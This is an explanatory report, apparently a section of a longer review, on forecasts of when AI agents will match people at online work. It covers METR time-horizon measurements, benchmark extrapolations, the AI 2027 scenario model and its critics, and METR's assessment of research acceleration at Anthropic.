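The AI Digest participants were about right on benchmarks for 2025, and their median date for HLMI was 2030, so the AI Futures Project noted that AI would "naively" seem to be on track for 2030. The inference is weak because participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it by 2030. They were slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within chance.

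Forecasters who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about what follows. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027* and at one point had a median forecast of about 2031 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Ege Erdil, who expects the full automation of remote work to take about two decades. An important part of their disagreement is over how much a high benchmark score reveals about real work, which even an accurate forecast of scores cannot settle.

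The 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on catastrophes by 2100. Predicting catastrophes is different from predicting when agents will outperform people, but in both cases it is hard to judge a distant forecast by a near one. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

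Short-term results are more useful for correcting a forecast than for choosing between forecasters. Suppose someone expects a milestone in ten years, and progress turns out to be 30% to 50% faster than they assumed, as Cotra found with her list. If that pace continued, the milestone would arrive after about seven or eight years, so a forecast of 2036 would become 2033 or 2034. The correction would be much smaller if it were based only on her forecasts for organising. Any such correction also assumes that the remaining obstacles are like those AI has already overcome, and one year of results isn't enough to test that assumption.

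A growing share of forecasts comes from AI, which by 2026 was about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, though it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions could be answered from databases and that the AI systems might be copying market prices. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI has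 caught up on traditional questions but writes that researchers still need to learn how quickly its accuracy falls on other kinds.

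## Extrapolating from past progress

METR, the research group that measures time horizons, estimated that in March 2025 the best agents could complete about half of the computer tasks that take a person two minutes. If that task length keeps doubling every four to seven months, agents will complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month between 2029 and 2032. Scores from 2026 fit the faster rate. But the projection assumes that growth will continue at a similar pace on much longer tasks, and that the tasks METR can measure resemble the rest of online work.

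### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and other tasks take up to 30 hours.

The researchers paid skilled professionals to do the tasks and timed them. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without human times, they estimated the length themselves. Each model then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers scored each try as a pass or a fail.

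For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

The fit gives values for h and β. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

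The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives h·2^(−ln 4/β), which is about a fifth of h when β is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

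### The trend in software

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means they have doubled at a roughly steady rate. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. By extending the line, they reached a central estimate that horizons would be one working month (167 hours) long in mid-2029.

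Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, used a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 |
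| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 to 3 h 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 | 1 h 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 | 2 h 50 to 12 h 9 |

By February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, METR was running out of long tasks. It had usable human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. METR now warns on its dashboard that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

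*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

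If those figures are right, progress has been much faster than the original trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, doubling every seven months, would have been under seven hours by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Doubling every four months would have given 27 hours, short of a 40-hour week. A 40-hour horizon at 50% success suggests a horizon of about eight hours at 80%, more than twice what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected for the end of 2026. At the current pace, software horizons would reach a working month in spring 2027, two years ahead of the original estimate.

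*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) takes up a sizeable share of computing power. No slowdown was visible by November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI may already be speeding up research there, which would tend to make growth faster.

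### Computer use, two years behind

Software horizons are weak evidence about online tasks unless other kinds of work follow a similar trend. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and coding, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, the tests of computer and web use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two minutes in March 2025. But they were doubling at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

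The evidence for the two-minute estimate is weak. Public leaderboards list only a total score for each agent, which is not enough to work out both h and β. METR therefore assumed that β was 0.6, as in software, and searched for the h at which the curve's average prediction matched the agent's score. For OSWorld, METR estimated human times by dividing the lengths of recorded demonstrations by 0.72 to allow for people's failures.

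An error in the slope, β, would directly distort the estimated doubling time. Suppose agents' scores on tasks of one length rise from 20% to 40%. The horizon has doubled 1.6 times if β is 0.6, but 3.3 times if β is 0.3. METR saw this problem on a coding benchmark where it could check the slope. The true slope was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut made horizons seem to grow faster than they did.

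METR had no results for individual tasks, so it could not confirm that longer OSWorld tasks are harder for agents. Longer software tasks are usually harder, but the length of a video hardly affects how well models answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance coding job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Time can also be a poor measure of how much work a computer task involves. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a test across five operating systems, people needed about 46 steps per task on Android and 89 on macOS, but the Android tasks took them longer. Slow menus and app launches take up time without making a task harder to work out.

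The forecast depends partly on why agents were so far behind. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. By late 2026, the best agents in Artificial Analysis's office tests hardly ever clicked in the wrong place. If poor clicking was most of the problem, computer use could improve faster than the software trend for a while and catch up. METR had too few examples of lagging fields to say whether they tend to catch up or stagnate. In self-driving, the slowest field it examined, the doubling time was about 20 months.

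### From two minutes to a working month

A projection needs only a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. The number of doublings is log₂(target ÷ start). Going from two minutes to 1.6 hours, the median length of a task in OSWorld 2.0, takes 5.6 doublings (a factor of 48). Reaching 167 hours, or a month of work, takes 12.3 doublings (a factor of about 5,000). Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long.

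Requiring 80% success adds 2.3 doublings, because the horizon at that success rate is about five times shorter. Requiring 99% adds 7.7 doublings. Counting from March 2025 gives these dates.

| Task length and success rate | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 hours, 50% | 5.6 | January 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 1.6 hours, 80% | 7.9 | Late 2027 | Late 2029 |
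| 167 hours, 50% | 12.3 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| 167 hours, 80% | 14.6 | Early 2030 | Late 2033 |
| 167 hours, 99% | 20.0 | Late 2031 | Late 2036 |

The last row is only an illustration. Replying to critics in METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. METR has 228 tasks across all lengths.

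Extrapolation gives a date in the mid-2030s only if the standard of reliability is very high or growth is slower. For agents to first complete month-long tasks half the time in mid-2035, horizons would have to double every ten months. For 80% success, they would have to double every eight months or slightly more. Both rates are slower than the software trend but much faster than the self-driving trend. At the self-driving rate, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2045.

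A month may also be more than most online work requires. METR explains on its dashboard that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Much long online research can be divided in the same way. Compiling a table of driving charges from dozens of city websites may take a person a day, but most of that time goes on separate lookups of a few minutes each. An agent with a fairly short horizon could do those lookups, though it would need to be very reliable to get the whole table right.

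### Checking the first step

Results on the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* can be used to check the first row of the table. The best strict scores by autumn 2026 ranged from 32% on the unmodified test in Steel.dev's list to 44% in Snorkel AI's. With β at 0.6, a horizon that doubled every four months would have reached 54 minutes in October 2026, which implies 38% success on a 1.6-hour task. Doubling every seven months would have given a horizon of 13 minutes and 15% success. The results clearly favour the faster rate.

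Scores of 32% to 44% imply horizons of roughly 40 to 74 minutes and doubling times of 3.6 to 4.4 months. These figures depend on the assumed slope. If β were only 0.3, a score of 32% would imply a horizon of 17 minutes and a doubling time of about six months. The comparison also treats tasks of many lengths as if they all took 1.6 hours, and OSWorld 2.0 includes kinds of work that the original did not.

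The result on the original OSWorld is less clear. On two-minute tasks, the four-month rate implies a score of 79% for December 2025, and the seven-month rate implies 68%. The best system scored 72.6%.

Progress so far may also have been over the easiest range of task lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to METR's software data. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Moving from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. Agents seem to have made the easier of these moves in computer use since March 2025. If difficulty is similarly flat across short web tasks, which nobody appears to have tested, the next few doublings will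 be slower. However, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and software horizons kept growing quickly after passing 30 minutes.

### Forecasting scores from release dates

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extrapolated benchmark scores directly. Their method has two steps. The first uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by whom they beat. On the website Chatbot Arena the players are language models, and visitors vote for the better of two answers. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of the leading models by release date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score:

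Elo rating = c × release date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × Elo rating + b)))

The first equation converts a future date into a rating, and the second converts that rating into a forecast score. Because the first equation estimates how fast the frontier moves, it can only use data from the few record-setting models. The second has more data because it can also use weaker models.

To test the method, the researchers sorted 38 models by date, fitted the equations to the older ones and predicted the scores of the newer ones. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from dates. Replacing Elo with a composite of other benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but too few of the latest models had all the scores needed to calculate the composite.

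They made separate forecasts for agents in a plain scaffold and for the best agents anyone had built. The scaffold made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the median forecasts from AI Digest's survey and with the best results by the end of 2025.

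| Benchmark | Plain scaffold | Best agent | AI Digest median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The results are record scores, so they mainly test the forecasts for the best agents. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were six points too high on software bugs and 16 points too low on hacking. For RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, they made only the cautious forecast because no scores from highly tuned agents were public. That forecast was far too low. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because their equations did not account for the recent practice of letting models reason at length before answering.

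AI Digest's participants, who used no common formula, did about as well as the extrapolation on the first two benchmarks and much better on the third. A simple extrapolation was therefore roughly as good as informed people over one year, at least where it had data on the best agents. None of the three benchmarks tests web use. The method also helps little with forecasts for the 2030s, because once scores are near a benchmark's maximum, the S-shaped curve can't predict further progress. Time horizons avoid this problem as long as someone keeps making longer tasks.

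### Does the curve create the trend?

Some critics suspect that METR's straight line is a product of its method. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed all six tasks of two to four hours. The topics of the tasks are public, so a company could, even unintentionally, raise its models' horizons by training them on similar tasks.

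The author also reproduced the trend from each model's overall score, without knowing which tasks it had passed, by assuming a logistic curve with a fixed slope. On this view, the steady doubling follows almost automatically from the choice of curve.

A METR employee replied in the comments by fitting a straight line instead of the logistic curve. The fit was poor, but horizons still grew exponentially. The employee explained that METR's task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and that models' raw scores on them rise at a fairly steady rate, so almost any reasonable curve produces exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length and found much the same trend, with wider error margins. The post's author then moved towards the view that the choice of curve does not matter.

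Later checks support METR's estimate of the growth rate more than its estimates of individual horizons. In March, METR (2026) tried eleven other ways of fitting Claude Opus 4.6's results. The reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. At a doubling time of four months, a difference of that size moves a projected date by only about ten weeks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including the attempts where people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth rate could be wrong.

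It is harder to tell how much more capable a model is when its time horizon doubles. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon, with a raw score of 75% against 70%. The commenter doubted that Opus 4.5 was twice as good at software engineering as the earlier Opus 4.1. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical puzzles, treats horizons as a useful summary of one benchmark and warns against reading them as fixed properties of a model. This is a reason to trust a projection about online tasks more when it predicts a score on a known test than when it predicts something like "month-long work".

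### Tasks that are easy to score

METR needs tasks that a program can mark, and these are also the easiest tasks for companies to train models on. Kwa accepts this problem in his reply to critics, saying that a benchmark has to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating ability, which is hard to achieve.

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and the cleaner tasks. This suggests that messiness delays when models reach a given level of performance but doesn't slow their improvement. The models tested were all released by early 2025, and even the messier tasks were clean enough to score automatically.

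The November 2026 update included new tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

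Data on how AI companies use their own models pose a stronger challenge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with horizons that others have extrapolated from benchmark scores. For the same models, the extrapolated figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the leading models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

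Part of this gap may come from whose working time is measured. On METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI and Google time employees who know the work, their horizons would be many times shorter than METR's for the same ability. Critics of Naam's comparison have also suggested that some of the companies' real tasks may be impossible.

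Neither point explains the slower growth, which is the more damaging finding for anyone projecting a date. However, four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, and the data concern research work. Many online tasks, such as completing a form or ordering the right printer cartridge, are easier to score because they clearly succeed or fail. Progress on benchmarks should carry over better to such tasks than to choosing a research direction.

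### Ten-minute tasks that remain undone

In 2025, agents' time horizons on software tasks had just passed an hour. Epoch AI objected in *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* that if agents could do hour-long tasks, they should already have taken over the ten-minute ones. People were still writing emails, for example, even though most take only a few minutes.

Epoch AI gives three reasons. The first is that horizons depend heavily on the field. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they could do almost no office work. The second is that many real tasks need a success rate of 95% or more, and extending METR's curve to 99% cuts a one-hour horizon to less than a minute.

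The third reason is that real tasks depend on information from outside the task. Answering an email about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. Following up on a conversation requires knowing what people said. A model that writes better emails than most people may still be unable to do these tasks without that information.

METR agrees with most of this. Kwa writes in reply that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, and that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the business. It defends a narrower claim, that horizons on well-specified tasks grow exponentially and that the growth rate is more informative than any single horizon. The progress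 of software horizons since 2025 supports this claim.

Epoch AI had doubts about whether benchmarks reflect real work, but its own short-term forecast for one benchmark was too optimistic. In the same article, it expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of 2025. They reached 72.6% by then and 85% about six months later.

The objection still had force in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. This matters more for online tasks that require an agent to know a lot about the person it works for. One instruction can contain everything an agent needs to buy a printer cartridge, but answering a week of someone's email may require knowledge built up over months of working with them, even if each reply takes only two minutes to write.

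## Scenario models and arguments about acceleration

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Ege Erdil doesn't expect AI to automate remote work until about 2045. Much of the disagreement is over how far AI can speed up AI research.

### From a trend to a scenario

A scenario model differs from a fitted trend mainly in assuming that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement (RSI).

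Suppose a milestone is four years away at the historical pace. If AI makes progress 1.5 times as fast in the first year and twice as fast in the second, those two years bring 3.5 years' worth of progress. The remaining half year's worth takes about ten weeks at 2.5 times the historical pace. The milestone then arrives after 2.2 years instead of four, but only if all three guesses about speed are right.

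The scenario still starts from measured trends. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a straight line on a graph "a great place for a forecast to start."

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The model does not forecast AI performance on online tasks, but in the scenario, superhuman coders speed up AI research, which leads to systems that surpass people in other fields.

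One of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the task length at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 80% of the time, and counts the doublings needed to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months. The method then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortens the total because AI would help with the research.

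The authors disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months, while Lifland's was ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. They also gave a 40% to 45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. These choices give the following dates, counting from March 2025 and leaving out the later adjustments.

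| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last strongly affects the forecast. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the method would reach any horizon, even a million years, by December 2028. Lifland and Jurkovic supported the assumption by citing METR's faster growth in 2024 and 2025, which was based on few models. They also argued that moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge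 that disagreement about this assumption can produce vastly different predictions, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough to automate coding.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, the test of machine-learning research, which the authors expected AI to saturate in about 2026. It then adds the months needed to close seven gaps between the benchmark and the job, such as handling larger codebases. At the 2024 pace of progress, the median estimates add up to roughly 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

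The largest disagreement is over how long AI agents will take to become able to work from a vague description, without ready-made tests to check the work. Jurkovic allowed three months for this, and the FutureSearch forecasters allowed 18. This ability matters for online work too, because many requests from managers and clients are just as vague.

Here too, AI's help with research brings the forecast date forward. An error in the code exaggerated this effect, making the median forecast about nine months too early. In one example, halfway to a superhuman coder, progress ran at about 3.1 times the normal pace instead of the intended figure of about 1.9.

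After allowing for events outside the model, such as wars or new laws, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028, Lifland 2030 and the FutureSearch forecasters 2033.

### How AI 2027 did on computer use

In the scenario, companies advertise agents in mid-2025 as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up the month's expenses in a spreadsheet, but few people use them. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that these agents would score 65% on OSWorld. They expected unreleased models to reach 80% in December 2025 and public ones in April 2026.

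Progress was slower at first. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a forum post written soon after OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, put the best OSWorld score at 45.2%. The score had risen seven points since the scenario came out, rather than the forecast 27. But a system built on GPT-5 scored about 70% on the corrected version of the test in early October. The best score at the end of the year was 72.6%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0% by June 2026. Scores therefore reached 65% about two months later than forecast, and public models reached 80% at most about two months later than forecast.

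The scenario was also right about adoption. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, another outside review, agents were not widely used. The review added that they could soon buy things through Shopify and Etsy, but not yet on DoorDash.

Reviewing their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and a month later the group put it at 70% to 90%. Coding was among the areas that fell short. The predicted best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

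The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction one uses. The AI Futures Project found that horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of its model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

In the typical run, AI can also complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% success by the end of 2026. That now looks too optimistic, because September's leading models are estimated at about eight and 27 hours, two to four doublings short. The gap is far larger on companies' own work, where Naam calculates that the original scenario's horizons are 111 times those OpenAI measured internally and 114 times Google's.

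### The authors' changing dates

| Forecast published | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| Spring 2026 | Full automation of coding | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028 |
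| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 for all the authors |

The spring figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which counts coding as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Replacing the best researchers is harder because they also choose what to investigate, so the move from mid-2028 to 2027 understates how much the authors changed their minds.

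In their November update, Lifland and colleagues made several simple extrapolations, including one of how much AI company employees say AI speeds up their work and one of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. These gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

They also reran the analysis with their simulation model from August, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of at least roughly 1.7 by November 2026, their reading of METR's findings. In those futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers is February 2027. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. Such an unexpected speed-up is a reason to doubt the model as well as to expect faster progress, and the group has not settled on an explanation. The agreement between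 the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them use data from the same company.

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, which the authors themselves recommend doing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the November change. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed employees about 15 times and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

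The published calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

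Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

It is even harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses about 80%. Applying that share to a rise from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. If the true overall figure were 1.3, AI would account for a rise to only about 1.24, close to what some researchers had already expected for 2026.

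Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, which she calls a "naive extrapolation". That would make her 2023 median forecast for remote jobs, about 2036, far too late. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

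### Why progress might be slower

Erdil doubts that the loop will run so fast. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argues that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time, so automating the researchers still leaves computing power as a bottleneck. For example, if experiments take up half of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed.

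Erdil also thinks AI lacks abilities that remote jobs require, such as keeping a long project coherent. Past advances of this size took enormous increases in computing power, and companies cannot keep raising their spending at the recent rate indefinitely. He therefore expects AI to take decades to gain these abilities, even if benchmark scores rise quickly.

This argument concerns how far the acceleration can go, so a doubling of pace at Anthropic does not refute it. Mowshowitz reads METR's assessment as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns so far, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

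Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept much more of the case for rapid progress. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to remove such delays where they safely can.

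The same disagreement applies to online work. A company may have an agent that can process expense claims but still need to decide who is liable for mistakes, rewrite its rules and give the agent access to its accounts. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. That claim concerns employment, so it could be true even if agents outperformed people at every online task.

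Kapoor and colleagues also argue that there is a "growing chasm" between agents' ability on tasks whose results are easy to verify and their ability on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a likely reason, which is that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is less well defined.

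The gap is a serious problem for forecasts that start from METR's assessment, because the doubling of pace applies only to well-specified tasks. It matters less for simple online purchases than for work that a program cannot easily check, such as choosing the best supplier for a new business.

### Online work in 2030 and 2035

Neither the AI Futures Project nor its critics give separate dates for online tasks. The table infers what their broader views imply.

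| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI probably beats top experts at virtually all online work | The same, with more confidence, unless someone slows development |
| Erdil | AI does many separate tasks well, but probably not whole remote jobs | Full automation of remote work is still less likely than not |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI is much better at checkable tasks than at open-ended ones | Use depends heavily on how far organisations have adapted |

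All three views are compatible with agents outperforming people at short, well-defined tasks such as filling in forms, so further gains on OSWorld will do little to distinguish between them. Open-ended work is a better test. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

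The groups then imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. Their medians became 20.5% and 18%, so this result would remove most of their disagreement. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, the medians would have changed little, because many participants already expected that. The samples were very small, but the answers suggest that repeated tests of open-ended research, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run, will be more informative than another record score on a benchmark of checkable tasks.

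Evidence about acceleration should come sooner. If METR's estimate is right and the speed-up is compounding, scores, including those of other developers' public models, should rise even faster during 2027. A steady pace of about twice the old rate would fit Erdil's view better. The equivalent test for online work is whether agents can manage something like a busy inbox for a month with few corrections. If they can and most employers still don't let them, organisations will have become the main obstacle, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

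## Predictions by companies, investors and analysts

Several executives and investors predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and take over people's online errands. By the end of that year, agents had started to change how programmers worked, but few people trusted one to book a hotel room. Sceptics were more accurate about 2025, partly because they often predicted that existing problems would continue. Analysts had made similar forecasts in the 1990s about agents that would shop and plan trips, but they were about 25 years too early.

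### How companies and analysts arrive at a date

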